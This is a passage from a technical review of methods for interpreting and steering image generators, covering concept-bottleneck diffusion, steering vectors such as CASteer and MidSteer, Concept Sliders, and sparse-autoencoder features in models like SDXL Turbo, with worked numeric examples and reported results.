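It is unclear whether VHCB is post-hoc, because the abstract doesn't specify whether the generator was trained with the layer or frozen. Martínez-García and colleagues present VHCB as a layer for concept bottleneck generative models. Ismail and colleagues, who introduced these models, trained the layer and generator together, but a layer that takes internal activations as input could also work with a frozen generator. The difference matters when adding the layer to an existing model, because a frozen generator can't adapt to binary inputs as a jointly trained one can.

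### Diffusion along concept channels

In diffusion models, the bottleneck's position is a problem as well as its contents. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual built-in design, which replaces the middle of the U-Net with a concept module. The concepts exist only inside the network, so at every denoising step the module must again infer them from the noisy input or receive target values from the user.

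*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* introduces CBDiffuse, which uses some channels of the array that the diffusion process denoises to represent concepts. The model learns to denoise along these channels with the help of a training procedure called concept masking. The concept channels are present at every sampling step, whereas the CB-AE for DDPM is used only in the late steps.

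This position should also stop skip connections from bypassing an edit, because the edited value is part of the network's input and so reaches the skip connections too. Unlabelled channels could still contain information that conflicts with the edit.

CBDiffuse was more steerable than earlier methods on CelebA-HQ and CUB, but it isn't post-hoc because it changes the space in which diffusion takes place. A denoiser trained on the old space can't simply continue in the new one. CBDiffuse is therefore an option for someone about to train a generator anyway, but the owner of a finished text-to-image model would have to train a new diffusion process to use it.

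## Steering with a fitted direction or a small weight adapter

The owner of a finished text-to-image model has a much simpler option than a bottleneck, which is to add the same vector to the latent every time:

*w*′ = *w* + α*s*

The vector *s* is a direction for one concept, and α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α removes the concept. This method doesn't require training a decoder and, unlike the concept controller, doesn't require searching for a new δ for every image. The vector takes little computation to find, so it is also a natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

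### Finding the direction

The usual recipe is to average the latents of images that have the concept, average the latents of images that lack it, and subtract. Suppose a generator has a latent of two numbers, where the first controls the smile and the second opens the mouth:

| Faces | Latents | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | (3, 5) and (5, 5) | (4, 5) |
| Neutral | (0, 1) and (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

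The difference between the means is *s* = (3, 4). Adding it to the neutral latent (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which is a smiling face. But the edit also opens the mouth, because all the smiling examples had open mouths. If the two groups had equally open mouths on average, the difference would be (3, 0). This is why *Sampling Generative Networks* recommends balancing the images first.

It is also possible to repair the direction afterwards. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces with a GAN and had a classifier score them for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute they looked for a flat boundary in latent space between faces with and without it, and used the perpendicular to that boundary as the direction. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, they subtracted the overlap between the two directions:

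*n*₁ − (*n*₁ · *n*₂) *n*₂

In the example, the direction for an open mouth is *n*₂ = (0, 1), and its overlap with (3, 4) is 4. Subtracting 4 × (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which adds a smile without opening the mouth. The repair fails if two attributes share the same direction, because the subtraction leaves nothing.

This work began with *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), a shorter version of the same study. GANSpace (2020) needed no labels because it applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to a GAN's latents or internal features. Researchers then found similar directions in the middle layers of a diffusion model's U-Net, which they called the "h-space". *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites both lines of work as forerunners of its method, which moves the direction from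 the latent into the generator's weights. Others kept adding vectors to activations but chose different layers, partly because diffusion transformers have no narrow middle layers.

### Removing a concept with CASteer

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu et al., 2025) steers the cross-attention layers, where many text-to-image models pass information from the prompt to each patch of the image. It generates images from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man", and averages each layer's output over all patches. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector for that layer and denoising step. It uses 50 pairs for a concrete concept like Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one like nudity.

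To remove the concept, CASteer first measures how much of it each patch's output *c* contains, using the dot product with *s*, and then subtracts a multiple of that amount:

*c*′ = *c* − β (*s* · *c*) *s*

If a patch's dot product is 5, setting β to 1 changes it to 0, and setting β to 2 changes it to −5. Gaintseva and colleagues use 2, which reflects the output without changing its length. But this also changes a dot product of −5 to 5, adding the concept where it was absent. A clipping rule prevents this by changing only patches with a positive dot product.

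A detector found 646 exposed body parts in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated without steering from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. With CASteer it found 12, or 7 with clipping, compared with 18 for the best earlier method. On ordinary prompts, the steered model's images had an FID of 13.02, slightly better than the unsteered model's 14.04. CASteer did less well when Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for seven kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, violence and self-harm. The share of images flagged as inappropriate then fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%.

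### Switching one concept into another with MidSteer

Replacing a concept is harder than removing it. Reflecting along a direction from motorcycles to horses would swap the two, so an edit meant only to replace horses with motorcycles would also turn motorcycles into horses. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) derives a one-way alternative.

MidSteer is an affine change, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. Let *Z*₁ be 1 for images of horses and 0 otherwise, and let *Z*₂ be the same for motorcycles. Among all affine functions *f*, MidSteer picks the one that changes activations least, measured by the average squared distance, subject to this condition:

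Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*₁) = Cov(*X*, *Z*₂)

Each covariance is a vector that records how every coordinate of the activation varies with a label. The condition therefore requires the edited activations to vary with "horse" as the original ones varied with "motorcycle". The solution is easiest to read after shifting the activations to have a mean of zero and rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. If *a* is then the covariance vector for horses and *b* the one for motorcycles, the formula becomes

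*f*(*x*) = *x* + β ((*a* · *x*) / (*a* · *a*)) (*b* − *a*)

In words, it measures the horse component of *x* and replaces it with the same amount of motorcycle. The default β is 1. Here is an invented case with three coordinates, for horse, motorcycle and cow, in which the cow has a small horse component:

| Activation | After reflection | After MidSteer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
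| Motorcycle (0, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Cow (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |

MidSteer does not change the motorcycle because it has no horse component to replace. The method gives the cow no extra protection, and with β = 3 the cow would become (−2, 3, 3), with equal cow and motorcycle components.

The same theory shows that the plain formulas are good enough when the activations have a mean of zero and uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, projection is the smallest affine change that removes a concept. LEACE, an earlier method for erasing a concept, does not need these conditions, and Gaintseva and colleagues adapted it into a two-way switch called LEACE-Switch.

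They compared the three methods on SDXL, with 80 prompt templates and 10 images per template for each concept. A CLIP score measures how well an image matches a word. FID here compares the steered images with the same model's unsteered ones, so a low number means that little changed. These are the results at each method's default strength:

| Method | Horse prompts, "horse" score | Horse prompts, "motorcycle" score | Motorcycle prompts, "motorcycle" score | Motorcycle prompts, FID |
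| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| CASteer (reflection) | 52.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 |

The reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only MidSteer did so without also turning motorcycles into horses. This is a clear advantage for MidSteer, although the comparison used the reflection without clipping. CASteer's clipping rule might have prevented much of the reverse switch, since motorcycle patches should have a negative dot product with a direction that points towards horses.

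For unrelated subjects, most of MidSteer's advantage is over the reflection:

| Method | Cow, CLIP score | Cow, FID | Pig, FID | Dog, FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 72.7 | – | – | – |
| CASteer (reflection) | 70.9 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 28.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 72.2 | 25.2 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| MidSteer | 72.2 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 |

MidSteer and LEACE-Switch are nearly tied here, so their shared correction for the mean and the correlations is probably why images of unrelated animals change less. But images of legislators, the only unrelated subject that wasn't an animal, changed least under the plain reflection.

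Images of cows also change much as the invented example predicts. When the MidSteer strength rises from 1 to 3, their "cow" score falls from 72.2 to 51.0 and their "motorcycle" score rises from 42.5 to 66.7, so most of the cows have presumably become motorcycles. MidSteer minimises the average change to activations, which doesn't guarantee that any particular bystander concept will be left intact. Switching horses doesn't require a strength of 3, but switching abstract concepts may. When used to turn violence into peace on SDXL, MidSteer lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 12.5 at strength 3 and to 6.0 at strength 5. Gaintseva and colleagues also credit MidSteer with the highest peace score, but in their own results plain steering scores 96.5 and MidSteer 94.0 at strength 5.

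### Training a slider for a named concept

*Concept Sliders* puts the direction into the weights instead. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix *W*₀:

*W* = *W*₀ + α*BA*

*B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide. If *W*₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The user can change α after training, so the adapter works as a slider.

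An age slider can be trained without any photographs. The frozen generator predicts the noise in a partly denoised image three times, with the prompts "person", "old person" and "young person". The adapter then learns to make the prediction for "person" match this target:

ε\* = ε(person) + η (ε(old person) − ε(young person))

This method again takes the difference between having a concept and lacking it, but uses noise predictions instead of mean activations. Changing age can still change race or gender too, so Gandikota and colleagues add terms such as race names to both prompts, compute the difference for each term, and sum the results. In a test on 2,500 images, this lowered a score for unwanted changes of race or gender from 0.36 to 0.10. Training a full-rank correction instead of a low-rank one raised the score to 0.19.

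On SDXL, the age slider raised the CLIP score for the target concept by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, a method that edits images through cross-attention. It also changed the rest of the image less, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.06, compared with 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. The "rusty" slider had about the same effect on its concept as Prompt-to-Prompt, but again changed the rest of the image less. People judged the hands distorted in 22% of 150 SDXL images made with a slider for better hands, and in 62% of 150 made without it.

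Sliders can also be trained on pairs of images, which helps with concepts that are hard to describe. Gandikota and colleagues used StyleGAN directions for features like the distance between the eyes to generate faces before and after each edit, then trained sliders on the pairs. This transferred some of the GAN directions to a diffusion model.

The time at which the adapter is switched on also affects the result. Gandikota and colleagues leave it off for the first denoising steps so that the original model determines the layout. Switching it on later preserves more of the picture but weakens the edit, and they found the best compromise between timesteps 850 and 750 out of 1,000. The best time probably depends on the concept. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, changed the prompt partway through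 generation in five text-to-image models and checked whether the new concept appeared. Weather, season and colour had to be added early, while age and gender could still be added towards the middle. They changed prompts rather than weights, so the exact times may not carry over to sliders.

Concept Sliders is still a common baseline. *CASL* (2026) compares against it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *FreeSliders* (2025) compares it with sliders that need no training. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one small adapter on a transformer-based model so that changing the sign of the adapter's weight switches the lights in a scene on or off.

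### Finding sliders without names

A slider requires somebody to think of the concept first. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and generate about 5,000 images from different noise. They convert the images to CLIP embeddings and run PCA, as GANSpace did with a GAN's own activations. For each principal direction *v*ᵢ they train an adapter so that switching it on moves the image's embedding that way:

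*L*ᵢ = 1 − cos(Δφᵢ, *v*ᵢ)

Here Δφᵢ is the change in the embedding. The adapters have no names until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images, labels each one from pairs of pictures made with and without it. The labels therefore describe the effects of interventions, not just correlations.

The main tests used a version of SDXL distilled to run in 4 steps, which makes less varied pictures than the original. Activating 3 of 32 sliders at random made the pictures more varied, and people judged the slider images more diverse than the distilled model's in 72.4% of comparisons. On a broad set of everyday prompts, a general set of 64 sliders improved the FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the undistilled model's 11.72. For art styles, people judged the slider images about as diverse as images prompted with real artists' names (chosen in 54% of comparisons) and more useful (chosen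 in 63%).

Gandikota and colleagues are only partly right to present the sliders as a decomposition of what the model has learned about a concept. The directions come from CLIP, so variation that CLIP doesn't capture can't produce a slider. When the team replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the sliders for "person" controlled finer details of faces. The generator could make both sets of changes, and the encoder determined which ones the method found.

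### Whether an adapter is post-hoc

Adapters are post-hoc only in a loose sense. The original weights stay frozen, and setting α to 0 restores the original model exactly, but at any other setting the generator runs on different weights. Training an adapter on before-and-after images could even add an ability the generator lacked, in which case the adapter would reveal little about the original model.

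Steering an activation can amount to the same thing, however. CASteer without clipping is a matrix multiplication, so if the steering vector is the same at every step, one can fold it into the layer's output weights:

*W*′ = (*I* − β*ss*ᵀ) *W*

The edited generator then makes the same images as the steered one without extra computation, and MidSteer allows this too. The correction is an adapter of rank 1. For any rank-1 adapter with *B* = *b* and *A* = *a*ᵀ, an input *x* changes the layer's output by α*b*(*a* · *x*), a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the input. More importantly, researchers compute a difference of means directly from the generator's activations, while an adapter comes from a separate training process that requires its own computation and can change many layers together.

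### What a direction explains

As with gradient steering, a successful edit doesn't show how the generator normally produces the concept. It also doesn't show which concepts a particular image contains.

The direction's dot product with a latent can sometimes be used to detect the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues mapped the dot product between SDXL's cross-attention outputs and their Snoopy vector at the first denoising step. The values were high in the patches where Snoopy later appeared, and low everywhere in images of Pikachu and of a dog. They also generated images with the cross-attention outputs replaced by the steering vectors alone, which shows roughly what a vector contains.

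But a direction that reliably adds a concept can still be bad at detecting it. With the smile direction (3, 4) from the first example, a neutral face with an open mouth at (1, 5) scores 23, while a closed-mouth smile at (4, 1) scores only 16. No threshold would classify both correctly, even though adding the vector to a neutral face produces a smile. A concept bottleneck autoencoder is trained to match its concept values to labels, so a user can check their accuracy. A slider provides no such value, so a user has to move it and look at the image to find out what it does.

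## Finding concepts without labels using sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands of features from a generator's activations alone. Researchers work out what the features mean after training, whereas most of the methods described so far require somebody to name a concept beforehand. Each feature has a value, which measures how active it is in an image, and a direction, which a user can add to the activations to steer the generator.

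### Training on a generator's activations

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL distilled to run in one to four steps. They generated images from 1.5 million captions and recorded what each of four transformer blocks added to its input. Each block produced a 16 × 16 grid of vectors per image, one for each patch, which gave 384 million training examples per block. The SAEs needed no labels because they were trained to reconstruct these vectors.

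For an activation *h*, the encoder computes a list of feature values *a*, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

*a* = φ(*W*_enc (*h* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *b*_dec + *a*₁*d*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d*ᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of length 1 that belongs to one feature. The expression inside φ gives every feature a score, and φ sets most of them to zero. SDXL Turbo's activations have 1,280 numbers per patch and the SAEs had 5,120 features, so an SAE is widest in the middle, where a CB-AE is narrowest. Researchers choose this shape because they suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions and give each concept its own direction. These directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

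The loss is the mean squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*, plus a sparsity penalty for some sparsity rules. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules. L1 sets negative scores to zero and adds λ(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ) to the loss. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature a trainable threshold, sets scores below it to zero, and adds λ to the loss for every active feature, however large its value.

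Suppose an activation has two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: "stripes" with the direction (1, 0), "fur" with (0, 1) and "tiger fur" with (0.6, 0.8). With biases of zero, there are two simple ways to rebuild *h* exactly. One is 3 units of stripes plus 4 of fur, and the other is 5 units of tiger fur. The second has a lower total (5 instead of 7) and fewer active features, so both kinds of penalty favour it. Now suppose that partway through training the encoder's scores are 0.4, 0.9 and 4.9:

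| Rule | Stripes | Fur | Tiger fur | Rebuilt activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | (3.34, 4.82) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.9 | (2.94, 4.82) |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) |

TopK comes closest because the other two features only repeat what "tiger fur" already supplies. Further training with L1 would push the two small values towards zero, since they add to the penalty and worsen the reconstruction. But L1 also shrinks useful values. With λ = 0.1, a tiger-fur value of 4.9 gives a lower loss (0.495) than the exact value of 5 (0.5).

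To steer, researchers usually add a multiple of *d*ᵢ to the original activation rather than replacing it with *ĥ*, because adding keeps whatever the SAE missed. The reconstruction can lose a lot; in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, SAEs with 20 active features captured only 57% to 63% of the variance in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### What the features do in SDXL Turbo

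Surkov and colleagues tested features by strengthening and weakening them while the model made an image. One prompt asked for a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Weakening one feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and weakening another removed the umbrellas.

The four blocks seem to have different jobs. The first one affects composition, including which objects appear and how they are framed. The last affects colour, texture and lighting, and the block before it adds local details. The block in the middle of the U-Net is harder to describe, because changing its features has subtle effects. When Surkov and colleagues strongly weakened a feature, pixels in the area where it was active changed 4.7 times as much as pixels elsewhere for the last block, but only 1.3 times as much for the composition block. (This follows the paper's text, since the caption of the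 table gives the two areas the other way round.)

Features were also more specific than single neurons. Images that strongly activate the same composition feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for images that activate the same neuron and 0.57 for random images. The difference was much smaller in the middle block, with 0.70 for features and 0.67 for neurons.

Although the SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, their features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in SDXL itself. SDXL required an adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance, which makes one prediction with the prompt and one without at each step, then amplifies the difference between them. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both predictions had almost no visible effect, because the change largely cancels in the difference. Adding the feature to the prediction with the prompt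 and subtracting it from the other worked best.

### When concepts appear during denoising

To study how concepts develop over time, which a one-step model can't show, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the first step, the middle and the end. To label the features, the researchers ran object detectors on generated images and named a feature after an object if the feature was active in roughly the same area as the object.

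They then used the active features to predict where each object in the prompt would end up. At the first step, the predicted and actual areas had an average overlap of about 0.26, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This is a rough prediction, but at that point the model's estimate of the final image shows nothing recognisable. By the middle of denoising, the overlap had stopped improving much.

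The researchers also tested whether they could change the picture at each stage. To move an object into one quarter of the image, they added the directions of its features there and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, everywhere:

| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Style edit "succeeded" | Perceptual change from the style edit |
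| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Compared with the 25% of objects that would land in the right quarter by chance, layout edits clearly work early and mostly fail later. The success rates for style edits are less informative because any increase in the image's CLIP similarity to the concept counted as a success. By this measure, 78% of final-stage edits succeeded even though they changed only minor textures. The average increase is better evidence that style is easiest to change in the middle stage, where it was about three times as large as at the other stages.

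Part of that difference may come from the choice of features. The researchers picked the style features by hand for the middle stage, then looked for matches at the other stages by comparing the object names attached to each feature. Object names describe a cartoon style poorly, so some early edits may have failed because they used the wrong feature.

Surkov and colleagues found a similar order in SDXL Turbo, with composition before texture and style, but across the blocks of a single pass rather than across denoising steps.

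### Finding the right feature among thousands

A user who wants a red dress has to find a suitable feature among several thousand unnamed ones. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, points out that most research has addressed a different task, working out what a given feature means.

One approach is to describe every feature in words and search the descriptions. Surkov and colleagues captioned each feature by showing 14 pictures to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. One caption was "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The captions were good enough only for the composition block. To check them, the team generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for a random baseline, so the captions are informative but often inaccurate.

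Text descriptions of features can lose information even when they are accurate. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image-recognition networks, not generators. They asked an AI model to predict which of two images would activate a feature more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CUB birds, with features from one of the networks, the model was right 59.0% of the time when given a text description and 64.3% when given the most strongly activating images. Adding weakly activating images raised this to 70.3%. Some features were active in nearly the same places but represented different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Example images alone can't distinguish such features, so Gu and colleagues recommend changing the feature and looking at the result.

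A second approach compares two generations. For their editing benchmark, RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. They averaged each feature's value over the animal in each image and computed

score of feature *i* = *a*ᵢ(pig) / Σ*a*(pig) − *a*ᵢ(bunny) / Σ*a*(bunny)

where each sum runs over all features. A feature that accounts for 6% of the pig's total activation and 1% of the bunny's scores 0.05. Adding the top features to the bunny and subtracting the lowest-scoring ones makes it more pig-like. This needs no names, but the user must first generate a picture of the pig. Anyone who can already get the desired picture from a prompt has less need for the edit, though the features do allow a blend of the two animals.

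Baker uses a similar score but compares the concept with many other concepts, counting only the patches that show the object. It then trains classifiers to separate those patches from the background, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked features that reaches 95% of the accuracy possible with all the features. The method needs example images for each concept, but no further images during the search.

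### Retrieving a feature with D-Scope

D-Scope, developed by Xu and colleagues, searches pictures with text, so it needs neither captions nor a paired image. Once per dictionary, they generate 10,000 images and record each feature's most active patch in each image. For each feature, they keep the 64 patches with the highest values, leaving out features active in fewer than 64 images.

SigLIP 2, a model that maps images and text into the same space as CLIP does, converts every patch into an embedding *e*ᵢⱼ of length 1. The average of a feature's embeddings, weighted by its value *a*ᵢⱼ in each patch and rescaled to length 1, is its visual centroid:

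*v*ᵢ = normalise(*a*ᵢ₁*e*ᵢ₁ + … + *a*ᵢ₆₄*e*ᵢ₆₄)

In direct retrieval, the user types a query such as "red dress", and D-Scope picks the feature whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to the text's embedding *t*. The trouble is that a feature for dresses in general may match this query better than a feature for red things. Contrastive retrieval therefore subtracts a reference text first:

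*r* = normalise(*t*("red dress") − *t*("dress"))

Here is an invented example in which embeddings have only two numbers, one for dresses and one for redness. Let "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" be (1, 0). The difference is (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after rescaling:

| Feature | Centroid | Direct similarity | Contrastive similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dresses | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.90 | −0.12 |
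| Red things | (0.10, 0.99) | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Direct retrieval picks the dress feature, which would do little to change the colour, while contrastive retrieval picks the red feature. Both methods always return the closest feature, even if the dictionary has no suitable one.

For the edit itself, a segmentation model marks the patches that show the dress in the unedited image. The generator then runs again with the same prompt and noise, and D-Scope changes the activation of each patch *p* at every denoising step *t*:

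*h*′ = *h* + *M*ₚ ρ *R*(*t*) *û*

The mask *M*ₚ is 1 on the dress and 0 elsewhere, and *û* is the retrieved feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. *R*(*t*) is the typical length of an activation at that block and step, which Xu and colleagues measured on 200 unedited images. The strength ρ is a fraction of that length, so ρ = 0.15 moves the activation at each patch of the dress by 15% of it. In one "red dress" example, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't improve the match with the query but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The mask limits where the direction is added, but later attention layers can spread its effects.

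On a benchmark of 1,000 edits, images edited using contrastive retrieval matched the queries better on average than those edited using direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons, although SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the images. Contrastive retrieval did not consistently preserve the surroundings better.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

D-Scope can retrieve only features that are active often enough to have 64 patches. To see how training affects this, Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries, each with 18,432 features, on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The dictionaries covered five layers, the three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the activations or setting the starting bias.

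They measured reconstruction by explained variance, where 1 is perfect. Utilisation is the share of features that were active at least once in the last 256,000 training activations. Coverage is the share of a sample of 184 features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. A few of the dictionaries show how far these can diverge:

| Generator and layer | Dictionary | Explained variance | Utilisation | Coverage |
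| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitro, layer 2 | TopK | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | TopK, mean-centred | 0.9450 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | JumpReLU, mean-centred | 0.9614 | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 14 | L1 | 0.9393 | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 14 | L1, mean-centred | 0.9456 | 85.7% | 66.3% |

The first dictionary reconstructs activations almost perfectly, but only one of its 184 sampled features had enough patches. The others may use memory without representing anything. This can happen because the loss mainly measures accuracy on whatever varies most, and a few features may be enough for that.

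The way Xu and colleagues compute explained variance can also make a dictionary look better than it is. They pool all activation values, so constant differences between channels count as variance. Suppose one channel is always −1 or 1 and another is always 99 or 101. A decoder that always outputs (0, 100) explains 99.96% of the pooled variance, even though it captures none of the differences between patches.

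Mean-centring starts the decoder's bias at the average activation instead of zero, so the features don't have to learn that average first. Centring, whether on the mean or the geometric median, increased utilisation in every matched comparison. With mean-centring, TopK had a median coverage of 75.3% and JumpReLU only 6.0%. Xu and colleagues trained each dictionary from only one random start, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

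Low coverage doesn't always mean that features are useless, since a feature for accordions could work perfectly and still be active in fewer than 64 of 1,000 images. D-Scope's own index is less strict because it uses 10,000 images, but it still includes only 41.3% of the features in the 30 layer-14 dictionaries used for steering.

The dictionaries with the fewest indexed features steered worst, as expected. Among the rest, indexing more features didn't reliably improve steering, and on Nitro it tended to go with weaker steering.

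### Finding what a generator leaves out

SAEs can also help explain a generator without steering it. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that generators produce too rarely or too often. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky the captions of 10,000 images from LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset. They then used an SAE with 32,000 features to compare the real images with the generated ones.

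This SAE reads the finished pictures, through an image-recognition network called DINOv2, and never sees the generators' own activations. For each feature *k*, the score is

δ(*k*) = sigmoid(average value in generated images − average value in real images)

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Both thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in the feature's average value. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood backgrounds and dark shadows under animals.

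The two Stable Diffusion models had similar blind spots, with a correlation of 0.82 between their scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated much less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three models drew. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors.

Some concepts may be missing from the generated images because the captions omit them. If a photograph shows a bird feeder but its caption mentions only a bird, a generated image without the feeder still matches the caption. Incomplete captions can't explain every case, because the models failed to draw a plain white document even when the caption specified one. The method also misses anything that DINOv2 represents poorly, and it can't locate the cause of a missing concept inside a generator.

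### Features that split a concept or only detect it

Sparsity can divide a concept in ways that people don't expect. In the tiger example, the sparsest code uses "tiger fur" alone, so the "fur" feature is inactive even though tigers have fur. A user who relied on the "fur" feature to detect fur would miss every tiger, and subtracting it to remove fur would leave tigers unchanged. Xu and colleagues cite research on this problem in language models, where it is called feature absorption.

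Concepts can also be spread over several features. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, several features were often active on the same area, such as the food in a bowl. The researchers suggest that one might represent food and another roundness, so they edited every feature labelled with the target object. Baker's method allows up to 64 features per concept. D-Scope uses only one, which makes an edit easier to inspect but may capture only part of the concept.

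A few features don't seem to represent anything in the scene. Some in Stable Diffusion 1.4 were active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. The researchers suspect that when TopK requires more features than an image has meaningful concepts, the SAE uses these features to reduce the remaining error.

Even a feature with a clear meaning may not control the image. In SDXL Turbo's middle block, Surkov and colleagues found features that were consistently active on necks or on the left side of faces, but changing them had little effect. In the block for local details, one feature was active on pavilions, but strengthening or weakening it didn't have the expected result. This can happen when later layers don't use a number that tracks a concept perfectly, as in the made-up generator described earlier.

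Xu and colleagues found a SANA-Sprint feature that separated images with and without nudity very well, with an AUROC of 0.980 on 118 test images (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the feature can be used to detect nudity, but they didn't test whether suppressing it removes nudity.

One experiment used sparse autoencoder features to try to remove ten art styles from generated images. During generation, it reversed the value of one feature per style, the one whose share of the total activation was highest compared with the other styles. With the selected SANA-Sprint dictionary, a classifier no longer recognised the mosaic style in any of the edited images, but it still recognised "neon lines" in 97.5% of them. On Nitro, the classifier failed to recognise the style in 90% of the neon images but in only 32.5% of the mosaics. The neon feature in SANA-Sprint may detect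 the style without producing it, or other features may produce it as well. Suppressing several neon-related features together would help distinguish these explanations, because the style should disappear if the dictionary had split it across those features.

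## Adding chosen concepts to a sparse autoencoder

An SAE trained without labels may have no feature for the concept a user wants. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how often this happens and then developed the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE), which adds the missing concepts.

### How much an ordinary dictionary covers

The main measurements come from an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of a CLIP image encoder. This encoder doesn't generate anything, so the steering experiments feed its edited activations to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The steering results therefore describe changes in LLaVA's text answers, not in generated images.

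Each feature got two scores. For interpretability, the tool CLIP-Dissect compared the feature's values across many images with CLIP's scores for how similar each concept name was to those images. The best-matching name became the feature's label, and the strength of the match was its score. For steerability, the researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high value, and asked for a one-word description. A feature labelled "bread" scored well if LLaVA answered "bread" or something close in meaning.

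Only 18.84% of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, and 36.26% scored below average on both. About 39% were above average on interpretability and 44% on steerability, so 17% would be above average on both even if the scores were unrelated. Interpretability is therefore a poor predictor of steerability. If the steerability threshold is instead the average score of the encoder's own neurons, the share of features above both thresholds rises to 29.14%.

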